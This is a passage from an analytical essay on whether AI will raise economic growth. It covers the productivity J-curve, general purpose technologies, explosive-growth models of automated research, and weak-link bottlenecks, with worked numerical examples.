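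The case shows that a technology can disappoint for decades before it raises productivity, but it can't show that AI will do the same, and it is a poor guide to how long a wait to expect. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, notes that steam power brought its main productivity gains only after 1830, more than a century after the first working engines, and that computing brought gains much sooner. He expects AI to be faster than the earlier technologies, though without the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict. The delays seem to be shrinking if steam is included, but those for electricity and computing were similar. About forty years passed between the first power stations and the boom of the 1920s, and about 35 between the integrated circuit and the boom of 1995. AI has one clear advantage, which is that an office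 with computers and an internet connection can start using it the same day, but redesigning the work around it may take as long as it did with earlier technologies.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesign also distorts the statistics, an effect that Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Rock call the productivity J-curve. Syverson explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the think tank Economic Innovation Group. Statisticians count a new office building as output, but they usually record no output when a firm pays its own staff to retrain and reorganize their work. They count the wages as a cost, even though the firm has gained an asset that will help it produce more.

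A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes 10 units of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to work on training and new procedures. Then those ten go back to making goods, and the new methods let all 100 workers make 11 units each a year.

| | Before | During the two years | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods made per year | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| New training and procedures per year, valued at cost | 0 | 100 | 0 |
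| Measured output per worker | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Full output per worker | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10% and then jumps by 22%, which looks roughly like a J on a graph. Full productivity stays level and then rises by 10%.

TFP is also hard to measure in the last stage. By then the firm has built up training and procedures worth 200 units. If capital of that value normally earns 15% a year, 30 of the 100 extra units are the return on that investment, and only 70 are a gain in TFP. Statisticians who cannot see the investment attribute all 100 to TFP. Missing the investment leads them to understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

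These hidden investments can be large. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that firms installing big planning systems almost always spend several times more on training and redesign than on the hardware and software. Syverson writes that, for earlier technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade and the total error could exceed 10%.

The firm in the example really does make 100 fewer units a year, and its customers have to do without them, so the dip is not just prosperity that the statistics have missed. The "full" figure of 10 also assumes that the reorganization was worth what it cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that the typical attempt at a transformation on this scale fails. If the new procedures turned out to be useless, the measured figure of 9 would have been correct all along. While the dip lasts, national productivity figures look the same whether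 the reorganization was worthwhile or not.

### Does generative AI pass the tests?

This matters only if AI belongs in the same class as electricity. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, resembles a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope.

In their scheme, a light bulb raises productivity once. If better lighting makes workers 5% more productive as it spreads over ten years, growth is about half a percentage point a year higher during that decade. Once every workplace has bulbs, workers keep the 5% gain, but growth returns to its old rate. A dynamo, which stands for general purpose technologies, keeps leading to new inventions. Each of these gives its own one-time boost to productivity, and if enough of the boosts overlap, growth stays high for much longer.

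Generative AI clearly keeps improving, as a general purpose technology should. Researchers have had to write harder and harder tests because the models kept matching human scores on the old ones. How widely it will spread is less certain. Studies of job descriptions suggest that AI could help with a broad range of work, but the surveys that Baily and colleagues cite found that large corporations accounted for most adoption and that a large majority of firms saw no use for it. Adoption has sped up since then, but Syverson, writing in August 2026, still finds a wide gap between information, finance and professional services, where firms use AI most, and mining, construction, hotels and restaurants, where they use it least.

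Whether generative AI will prompt further inventions is the hardest thing to judge this early. Its best-documented benefits come from people doing their existing jobs faster. Baily and colleagues cite one experiment in which call-center staff became 14% more productive and another in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. These gains are useful, but they resemble group drive, where the owner attached a motor to the old shaft and left the factory as it was. The equivalent of unit drive would be firms reorganizing around AI in ways that made no sense before.

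Baily and colleagues conclude that there is substantial evidence that generative AI is a general purpose technology. Syverson says only that it is "plausibly" the newest one. The label is little help in predicting how much AI will add to growth, or when, because past examples had very different effects over very different lengths of time. The list that Baily and colleagues reproduce runs from the domestication of plants to lean production, a way of managing factories. When David and Wright saw an earlier list of this kind, they worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

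Baily and colleagues warn that today's growth rate already includes the benefits of earlier computing, which are fading. Generative AI has to replace those benefits before it can raise growth. It could therefore be a general purpose technology and still only maintain the current growth rate, as Jones also suspects.

### A new way of inventing

The microscope represents a potentially more powerful kind of invention, one that makes it easier to invent. Microscopes let scientists see microbes, and what they learned changed medicine. Baily and colleagues think that generative AI is both this kind of tool and a general purpose technology, and Kishtainy agrees that it is a new method of invention. This answers Gordon more directly than the comparison with electricity does, because even if the easy inventions are gone, better research tools could make the difficult ones possible.

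The economic historian Joel Mokyr had already made scientific tools the center of his case against Gordon. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2017) argues that technology improves science by letting people observe and measure what their senses cannot. The telescope, the microscope and the barometer made much of the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century possible. X-ray crystallography, which works out the structure of molecules from how they scatter X-rays, revealed the shape of DNA and contributed to 29 other Nobel prizes. The new science then leads to better technology, including better instruments, and the process repeats. Even if inventors have already made the easiest inventions, Mokyr says, science lets them make harder ones.

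He thought computers and lasers would matter most in the coming decades. Scientists can use computers to find patterns in more data than any person could read, and to simulate new materials before making them. Lasers can cool samples almost to absolute zero, analyze the chemistry of a solid without any preparation, and detect gravitational waves. He thought that AI might become the world's most effective research assistant even if it never became the best researcher. He argued that annual TFP figures capture little of this, because a new instrument may benefit an unrelated industry many years later. He added that an observer in 1775 could have said of British steam power, as Gordon says of recent technology, that its effect so far had been minimal.

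Mokyr is convincing about how tools have advanced science, but less so about the pace. Scientists have had computers and lasers since the middle of the twentieth century, yet Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell steeply over the same period. The tools surely helped, but not enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the problems. If the necessary research effort doubles every 13 years, as the same team estimates, an AI system that doubled what every researcher could achieve would offset only about 13 years of rising difficulty. That would be a large but one-time gain. A lasting increase in growth would require the tool to keep improving quickly or to take over research altogether, which is what forecasts of much faster growth assume.

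### What would count against this view

The obvious objection is that supporters of this view can explain any absence of results as a lag. They can take rising productivity growth as evidence that AI is working and flat growth as a sign that it is still spreading. With the J-curve, they can even interpret a fall as a good sign. Syverson comes close to saying this when he writes that persistently slow measured growth, despite wide adoption, would not show that AI was having no effect. He is right about measurement, but if slow growth can't count against the view, its supporters need to say what could. In 2017 he and his co-authors accepted that the hopes for AI would be proved false if productivity growth never recovered, but they gave no date by which it should. Supporters might also keep moving the start of the lag. The 2017 article was about the machine learning of that time, and anyone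 making the same argument today can start counting from ChatGPT.

Data on individual firms should provide the earliest test of this view. When Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied corporate spending on computers, they found small benefits after one year and much larger ones later, peaking after about seven years. If AI follows the same course, firms that adopted generative AI in 2023 and reorganized around it should be well ahead of similar firms by about 2030. If careful comparisons in the early 2030s find no lead, delay will be a much weaker explanation for the missing gains.

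The J-curve also has a limit that economists can check. In the example, measured productivity falls only when the ten workers change jobs, and in the second year it stays low but stops falling. Hidden investment therefore holds down measured growth only while its share of output is rising. To hide one percentage point of growth every year for ten years, unmeasured spending on training and reorganization would have to rise to about a tenth of the economy's output. Even if accountants did not record that spending as investment, economists could look for it in payrolls, training budgets and consultants' bills. If they found nothing close to that amount, the J-curve could not be hiding that much growth.

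The remaining test is whether AI raises productivity across many industries, as electricity eventually did in almost every branch of manufacturing. AI may start in offices and software firms, as electricity started with lighting, but a general purpose technology should spread further. If by the late 2030s AI had made programmers and call centers much more productive but had done little for builders, hospitals or factories, it would be a valuable invention like the light bulb rather than a general purpose technology.

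## The view that AI will make growth faster than ever before

Microscopes and computers made researchers more productive but did not replace them. Those who expect AI to make growth faster than ever before think it could do researchers' jobs itself. A laboratory could then add researchers by running more copies of a program, without waiting for people to grow up and be trained.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) used the history of growth to explain this view. For most of history, more output meant more food, so the population grew, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880 this loop broke in the richest countries because families had fewer children as they got richer. Growth there stopped accelerating soon afterwards. If AI systems could do people's work, extra output could pay for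 more AI workers, and the loop would restart.

Davidson admits he is partly claiming that this time is different, since he expects AI research to yield much more than research has over the past century. But he also expects a return to the historical norm, in which the workforce grew along with output. On this view, the slowdown argument extrapolates from an unusual period. Whether he is right depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as machines add to research effort.

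### The idea production function

Economists describe the race between research effort and increasingly difficult ideas with an idea production function:

growth of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (the number of researchers, human or artificial) and c is a constant. λ measures how much growth increases when researchers are added. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth. If it is lower, growth less than doubles because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 3, once technology has doubled, the same researchers achieve only an eighth of the growth they did before.

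For growth to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

steady growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

If λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort that grows by 4.5% a year improves technology by 1.5% a year. These values are realistic, since Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at about 0.32 for American total factor productivity. Davidson expects growth to slow over the century unless AI prevents it, because the number of human researchers will probably rise more slowly. This puts him closer to Gordon than his title suggests.

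Now suppose that AI makes research effort grow by 45% a year. Growth then eventually settles at 15% a year, even though ideas are still getting harder to find as before. In this example, growth covers half the distance from 1.5% to 15% in about five years and reaches nearly 14% after ten. Research effort has to keep growing at 45%, since a single large increase would raise growth only temporarily.

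### Research that speeds itself up

Something outside the formula kept research effort growing in that example. But suppose that AI software does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers. S is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

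growth of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If β is larger, the problems get harder faster than the supply of researchers grows, and growth slows. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year and λ were 1.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
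| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |

With β at 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. Economists call this a singularity, and critics sometimes treat it as proof that the models are absurd. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that this one would stop applying before output became infinite. That is fair, but it means the formula is useful for predicting the first several doublings and little help in estimating where they would end.

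At the economy-wide value of β = 3, the software loop would fade almost at once, with each doubling taking four times as long as the one before. An explosion therefore requires software to be much easier to improve than technology in general, which it may be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates for several kinds of software in which doubling research effort more than doubled efficiency (λ/β above 1). MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a lot of room for improvement, because on one rough measure language models need 100,000 times as much computation as people do to learn, a gap that would take about 17 doublings of efficiency to close. But they put the chance of a self-accelerating software loop at about 50%.

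Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also gives odds of about 50% that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. (Forethought is the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay.) The odds rise to about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and to about 80% for one in which it expands chip production. The piece gives only qualitative reasons for these judgments. Chip factories take far longer to build than software takes to copy, so the loops Forethought considers most likely to accelerate would probably be the slowest to start.

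Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a software explosion with three quantities: the initial speed-up from automating research, the returns to further research, and the distance to the limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year. That would be remarkable for the AI industry, but faster AI progress isn't the same as equally fast economic growth.

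### When output pays for more workers

Economic growth could accelerate even if the software loop faded, because a richer economy can buy more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show how this works when AI can do essentially all human jobs.

Suppose output rises by 1% and the economy invests the usual share of the increase. In time it has 1% more machines, including the computers that run its artificial workers. If twice as many machines and workers can make twice as much, this raises output by 1%. The economy also has 1% more research effort, which, with λ/β at 0.32, eventually improves technology, and therefore output, by a further 0.32%. The original 1% has led to another 1.32%, which leads to a still larger increase, so growth accelerates even when β is 3.

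Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates if λ/β plus the percentage gain in output from 1% more machines is greater than 1. With λ/β at 0.32, the gain only has to exceed 0.68%, so growth could accelerate even if shortages of land or energy kept the gain somewhat below 1%. In today's economy, 1% more capital raises output by only about a third of a percent, because there are no extra people to use it. Even if research effort rose in step with output, the total would be about 0.65, and the feedback loop would fade.

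*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of such models, finds that automating production matters more than automating research. Machines that can build and operate more machines would raise growth dramatically even without further technological progress, while automating research alone might leave growth bounded. This complicates the common view that AI will transform research first and the rest of the economy will follow, because most production needs machines that can handle physical objects.

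Land and other natural resources would still be in fixed supply. If resources earn 5% of all income and machines earn nearly all the rest, Trammell and Korinek's formula makes long-run growth 20 times the rate of technological progress. When capital earns a third of income and the number of workers is fixed, the multiple is only 1.5. With technology improving by 1% a year, automation would raise growth from 1.5% to 20%. This assumes that the resource share stays at 5%. If machines were poor substitutes for land or minerals, that share would rise toward 100%, and scarce resources would limit growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon, since the share is not clearly rising and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth as sunlight.

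Artificial workers also have to be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that each needs as much computing power as a human brain, which on a mid-range estimate would have cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. An economy with no technological progress could then grow by 30% a year if it invested a fifth of its output, an ordinary share. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, as higher estimates suggest, the economy would have to invest all of its output. Falling hardware prices could close that gap in about eight years at the rate they cite. Robot bodies are a bigger difficulty. A spot-welding robot system costs around $100,000, and adding that to the $15,000 would raise the required investment to more than 80% of output.

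A one-time jump in output could also look like explosive growth while it lasted. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines took over 90% of tasks, output might rise a hundredfold, even with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.5. Output would grow 58% a year if the rise took ten years, but less than 10% a year if it took fifty. They trust this argument less than the others because it assumes almost unlimited machine labor on the automated tasks, but they estimate that all the computers in the world could have run at most about 100 million artificial workers.

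A bolder claim is that automating AI research would be enough to make growth explosive, because the artificial researchers would then solve every other problem. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides, starts from this claim. The working paper that followed, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), models several fields of research in which progress in one helps the others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, fitted to recent trends in AI, the economy reached a singularity less than six years after machines had taken over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

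The surprisingly small 5% shows how much two moderately strong loops can do together. But Davidson and colleagues call the simulation simple, and it depends on trends continuing far beyond the observed range. It also starts with software research fully automated, so the six years are not a forecast of when growth will take off.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, both philosophers by training, estimate that the world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. They get the second figure by multiplying two yearly trends. The computing power available for running AI systems rises about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold. For example, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late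 2022. In early 2025, a model that matched it on a broad test of knowledge cost $0.04.

If AI did work equal to 0.01% of human research and that work grew 25-fold each year, it would equal 0.25% after one year, 6% after two and 156% after three. Total research effort would barely change until shortly before AI overtook people, so a forecaster could expect explosive growth while the growth figures still look normal.

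This calculation holds only if AI systems can do all of a researcher's work. A program that can pass exams but can't run a research project adds little to research effort, however cheap and numerous its copies are. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the gap between test scores and real research, but think it fairly likely that AI will close that gap within a decade or two.

After that, they calculate, a 600-fold rise in total research effort over ten years would produce as much technological progress as a century at the usual pace. The required rise depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3, as in the worked example, it is about 1,400-fold, or slightly more than a doubling every year. Both figures are far below their conservative scenario, in which research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold over the decade.

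They recognize that thinking is only part of research, since drug trials take time and theorists need laboratories to test their ideas. To allow for this, they raise a rounded requirement of 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They argue that AI could choose experiments much more carefully, get more out of old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine.

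The averaging argument is plausible for a count of discoveries but weaker for living standards. A person with cancer can't use a better theorem in place of a better drug, and weak links of this kind could hold back the economy even while knowledge advanced quickly. The tenfold allowance is also a guess. It leaves a wide margin, since ten million is a thousand times the 10,000-fold increase then required, but if some experiments can't go faster, no amount of extra thinking will make up for them.

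### Has growth been speeding up for millennia?

Many people who expect explosive growth also think the long history of the world economy supports their view. In estimates used by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. Roodman's model, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, puts the first year of 30% growth at 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

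In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found support for the underlying mechanism. If more people means more ideas, regions that started with more people should have developed better technology. Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from each other. Davidson reports that their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. Two rankings of five items would match by chance only once in 120 tries. But geography may explain part of the result, because Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did.

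Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed Davidson's study, doubts that growth has accelerated smoothly. Estimates of output thousands of years ago are too few and uncertain to show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps. He suggests that it rose in separate episodes, one when people took up farming and another, lasting several centuries, around the Industrial Revolution. He also argues that new ideas were not the main source of growth before the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, past growth does not follow a smooth curve that can be extended to 2043.

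Roodman's own results partly support Garfinkel. Growth rose faster during the Industrial Revolution than the model predicts, and since 1960 it has been slower than predicted. Davidson attributes the recent error to falling birth rates, which broke the old feedback loop, and says that no one should trust such models for this century unless AI can replace workers. He adds that anyone who sees past accelerations as separate episodes still has to explain why there could not be another.

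That reply shows that another jump is possible, but not that one is likely. Two jumps in about 12,000 years is a chance of about one in sixty in any given century, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one in this century. AI may be that reason, but the forecast then depends on what AI can do and how much the economy gains from it. The models of artificial workers and researchers address these questions directly, and they don't depend on estimates of ancient output.

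### Diminishing returns to research

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that research on AI should get harder as the systems improve. Ideas have become harder to find in many fields, so he sees little reason to expect AI systems to design better successors at an ever faster pace.

He is right that advocates can't just assume ever faster self-improvement. But the formula already accounts for greater difficulty, since any positive β means that ideas are getting harder to find. For software, the outcome depends on whether β exceeds λ.

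Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law show that chip density grew about five times as fast as the research effort behind it, which gives a λ/β of 5. If returns in AI software are anywhere near as high, a loop in which AI improves its own software would accelerate. At 0.32, the value for the whole economy, the loop would fade, and Thorstad would be right about AI that improves only its own software.

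The evidence on software suggests acceleration but does not establish it, and returns could worsen as programs approach the limits of efficiency. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is less vulnerable to Thorstad's objection because growth in their model accelerates even at 0.32. Its main assumption is that machines can do nearly all work, including physical work.

### Computing power for experiments

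AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. With the same computers, better software could double the number of artificial researchers without doubling the number of large experiments they can run.

Suppose that researchers and experiments are equally important, so that S is the square root of the product of their numbers. Doubling the researchers alone raises S by 41% instead of 100%, which has the same effect as halving λ. In the β = 0.5 column of the table, this would exactly cancel the acceleration, so every doubling would take 12 months.

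Estimates based on past progress may also overstate the returns to software research. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing power behind leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, giving researchers more of it for experiments. An estimate that attributes all the progress to researchers would exaggerate what additional researchers could achieve with the same computing power.

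AI researchers could make better use of scarce computing power, up to a point, by spending the equivalent of years planning each experiment, testing ideas on small models first and dropping bad ideas early. More computers would help more, and companies already earning large profits from AI would have a strong reason to build them. But the chip factories and power stations needed would take time to build, so the shortage of computing power is a stronger objection to an explosion within months than to one over a decade or two.

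### How likely, and how soon?

Davidson gives a chance of more than 10% that world output will grow by over 30% a year at some point this century. He gets this figure by combining a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. Using the same 30% threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even. They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate, because it relies on applying the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

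The models leave out regulation, which might prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think it probably wouldn't, because the gains from AI would be so large that some countries would refuse to hold back. They compare this with England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning people from exporting machinery and skilled workers from emigrating. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway between the 1780s and the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. The example is good evidence that technology is hard to confine to one country. It is less relevant to rules on what AI may do within a country, such as in hospitals or courts, because a government can enforce those much more easily.

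Other economists have been far more skeptical. In the survey that Davidson considered the most comprehensive, every expert was at least 90% confident that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. The survey doesn't support Davidson, but because it didn't mention advanced AI, it also doesn't show that the experts had considered the argument and rejected it.

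The more optimistic estimates are also not independent of each other. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Davidson's study, also helped fund Erdil and Besiroglu's. Davidson later worked at Forethought, and Anton Korinek reviewed his study before writing a paper with him. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among economists who had worked separately, though this doesn't make their models wrong.

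Davidson also considered a test by the economist William Nordhaus, who had looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic data and found none. In 2021, Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that such growth would arrive within about 20 years. But if AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, the signs could appear much less than 20 years ahead, and ordinary growth today would be only weak evidence about the late 2030s.

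## The view that bottlenecks will keep the change gradual

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing power therefore grew roughly 45% a year for half a century, the same rate that the last section's worked example assumed for AI research effort. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. In his essay for the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Jones attributes this steady growth to the tasks that computers could not do. A computer can invert a matrix, a routine step in statistics and engineering, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains from AI only once machines can do the vast majority of such tasks.

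### Weak links

Jones calls these tasks weak links, and his standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 it launched in record cold, which made the rubber O-rings sealing its joints brittle. They leaked and the shuttle exploded, although most of its other parts worked. Michael Kremer, the economist who compared isolated regions, named a 1993 theory of economic development after those rings. Jones compares this kind of production to a 20-link chain, in which making 17 links infinitely strong can have modest effects because the other three still limit what the chain can hold.

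How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0.3, if a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms use only about 3% more of it. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite supply of some tasks.

Jones and Tonetti use this idea to explain why a century of automation raised incomes without speeding up growth. They treat production as a fixed list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. A firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and people mostly don't. A college graduate without a computer today is probably not much better at writing essays than one in 1950.

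They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But speeding up machines on the same tasks soon stops helping, because the tasks people still do limit total output. Growth continued because machines also took over more tasks, going from about a third of them in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

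So the key number is the automation rate, the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It has averaged about 1.7%. At that rate, people would still be doing half of their current tasks in 40 years.

### What infinite productivity would add

Weak links also allow a rough upper estimate of what AI could add by mastering one kind of work. In the model, output Y depends on the amount of each task through

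Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over tasks of (weight × amount of task^((σ−1)/σ))

Divide both sides by the left-hand side and each task's term on the right becomes its share of total cost, so the terms add up to 1. Now make one group of tasks, with cost share s, infinitely productive. The exponent is negative when σ is below 1, so that group's term falls to zero and the others still add up to 1 − s. Solving for the new level of output gives

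new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With s = 0.02 and σ = 0.3, unlimited free software would make the country about 0.9% richer. Cognitive labor, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, has a much larger share. Workers receive around two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, which makes s one third. Infinite productivity in cognitive work would then multiply output by (1.5)^(0.3/0.7), a 19% increase. (Their March 2026 draft gives 18%.) If the automated tasks made up 95% of costs, output would rise about 3.6-fold and then grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%.

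All of these results are sensitive to σ:

| σ | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive labor (one third) | 95% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | 2.1-fold |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20-fold |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4-fold | 8,000-fold |

At σ = 1 no task is essential any more, and infinite productivity in even one of them makes output infinite.

A different example in the published essay happens to give the same percentage. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones considers AI that replaces cognitive labor equal to 50% of all inputs and finds a gain of 19%. Because the share is larger but the gain is the same, σ must be lower, about 0.2. With a σ of 0.3, the gain would have been 35%.

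A 19% gain is substantial, although people usually quote these numbers to show how little AI might do. Spread over 20 years, it would add nearly 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, close to the lower end of a new wave. Even under Jones and Tonetti's cautious assumptions, full automation of office work would therefore do much to end the slowdown that Gordon describes, though free software alone would not.

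The 19% figure also assumes that displaced office workers do nothing, because the formula holds the amount of every other task fixed. They would probably move into other work. If they all took up hands-on work and were as productive per hour as the people already doing it, labor on those tasks would double, and the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. Few accountants would make equally good electricians, so the true figure is presumably lower. The difference between 19% and 48% comes entirely from what displaced workers do next, since σ and the technology are the same in both cases.

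### Is 0.3 the right number?

Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. A review of that literature puts the average estimate at 0.3, while two recent studies found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than any of these, because the published estimates include cases in which a firm moved a task from a worker to a machine. Their model counts those cases as automation, separately from σ.

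The argument is sound, but it sets only an upper limit, and that limit is uncertain. If the true elasticity between capital and labor is 0.7, an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks is quite possible, which would raise the gain from automating cognitive work from 19% to 50%.

Their other evidence is spending on computers. The share of American business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen as computing got cheaper, because firms would have used so much more of it. The falling share is good evidence that σ is below 1 for computers, but weaker evidence of how far below, and it isn't direct evidence about AI that does tasks computers never could.

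Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints on growth. On the formula alone, that seems right, because two people can agree about everything AI will be able to do and still differ enormously about growth if one thinks σ is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.75.

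### Two simulations

The formula compares two snapshots and leaves out research. To see how growth might change over time, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which inventing things uses the same tasks as making them. Better ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and the extra output supports more research. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback a flywheel. The weak links slow it, as does the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which is the same as in the last section's example (λ = 1 and β = 3).

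In the slower of the model's two simulations, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past automation | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement over people's, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
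| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The slow simulation is slower than Cowen's forecast. An extra 13% by 2060 is about 0.3 percentage points a year from 2020, compared with his half a point. Growth in 2075 would still be below 3%, a rate no leading economy has sustained, and people living through this period might never notice a change.

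But growth accelerates in both simulations, despite the phrase "tame the growth explosion" in the paper's subtitle. Even the slow simulation contradicts the slowdown argument in the long run. Its eventual growth rate depends on the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth falls back to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people themselves improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth climbs towards 19% a year. The three paths are practically identical for the next 75 years, so growth figures from this half of the century could not show which one the economy was on.

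Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth of total output

In the slow simulation, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. In the fast one, which has an automation rate of 4%, it is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth if Φ is below 1. The exact value in the slow simulation is 0.95, which gives the 19% growth when population grows at 1%.

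That figure deserves very little weight, because a Φ of 0.90 would have given 9%. In the January 2026 draft, the slow simulation was on the explosive side of the line. Projections for the next few decades are much less sensitive. The slow simulation put income in 2060 at 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% above in the March draft, and slides Jones showed in May put it slightly above the March figures. The fast simulation has changed more. Its growth rate for 2040 was nearly 10% in the March draft and 13% in a later version, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by a critic of the model.

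The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, but nothing like that happened in 2020, so its dates make more sense as years counted from whenever such a break begins. Growth reaches 6% after about ten years and nearly 10% after twenty, and the explosion comes after forty. If AI starts in 2030 to make every machine improve like a computer, the explosion would come around 2070.

Jones and Tonetti regard the simulations as two extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. Jones's summary in the May slides is that growth could explode, "but slowly!" He also predicts there that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He warns in the essay that his perspective is "inherently speculative" and will probably turn out wrong in many ways (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*).

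Some of the change might also not show up as economic growth. Conversable Economist, whose author is managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that AI's largest benefit could be better treatments for cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's. Several more decades of healthy life would be a radical change, and it could happen while the economy grew at 2.3%.

### How ChatGPT measured automation

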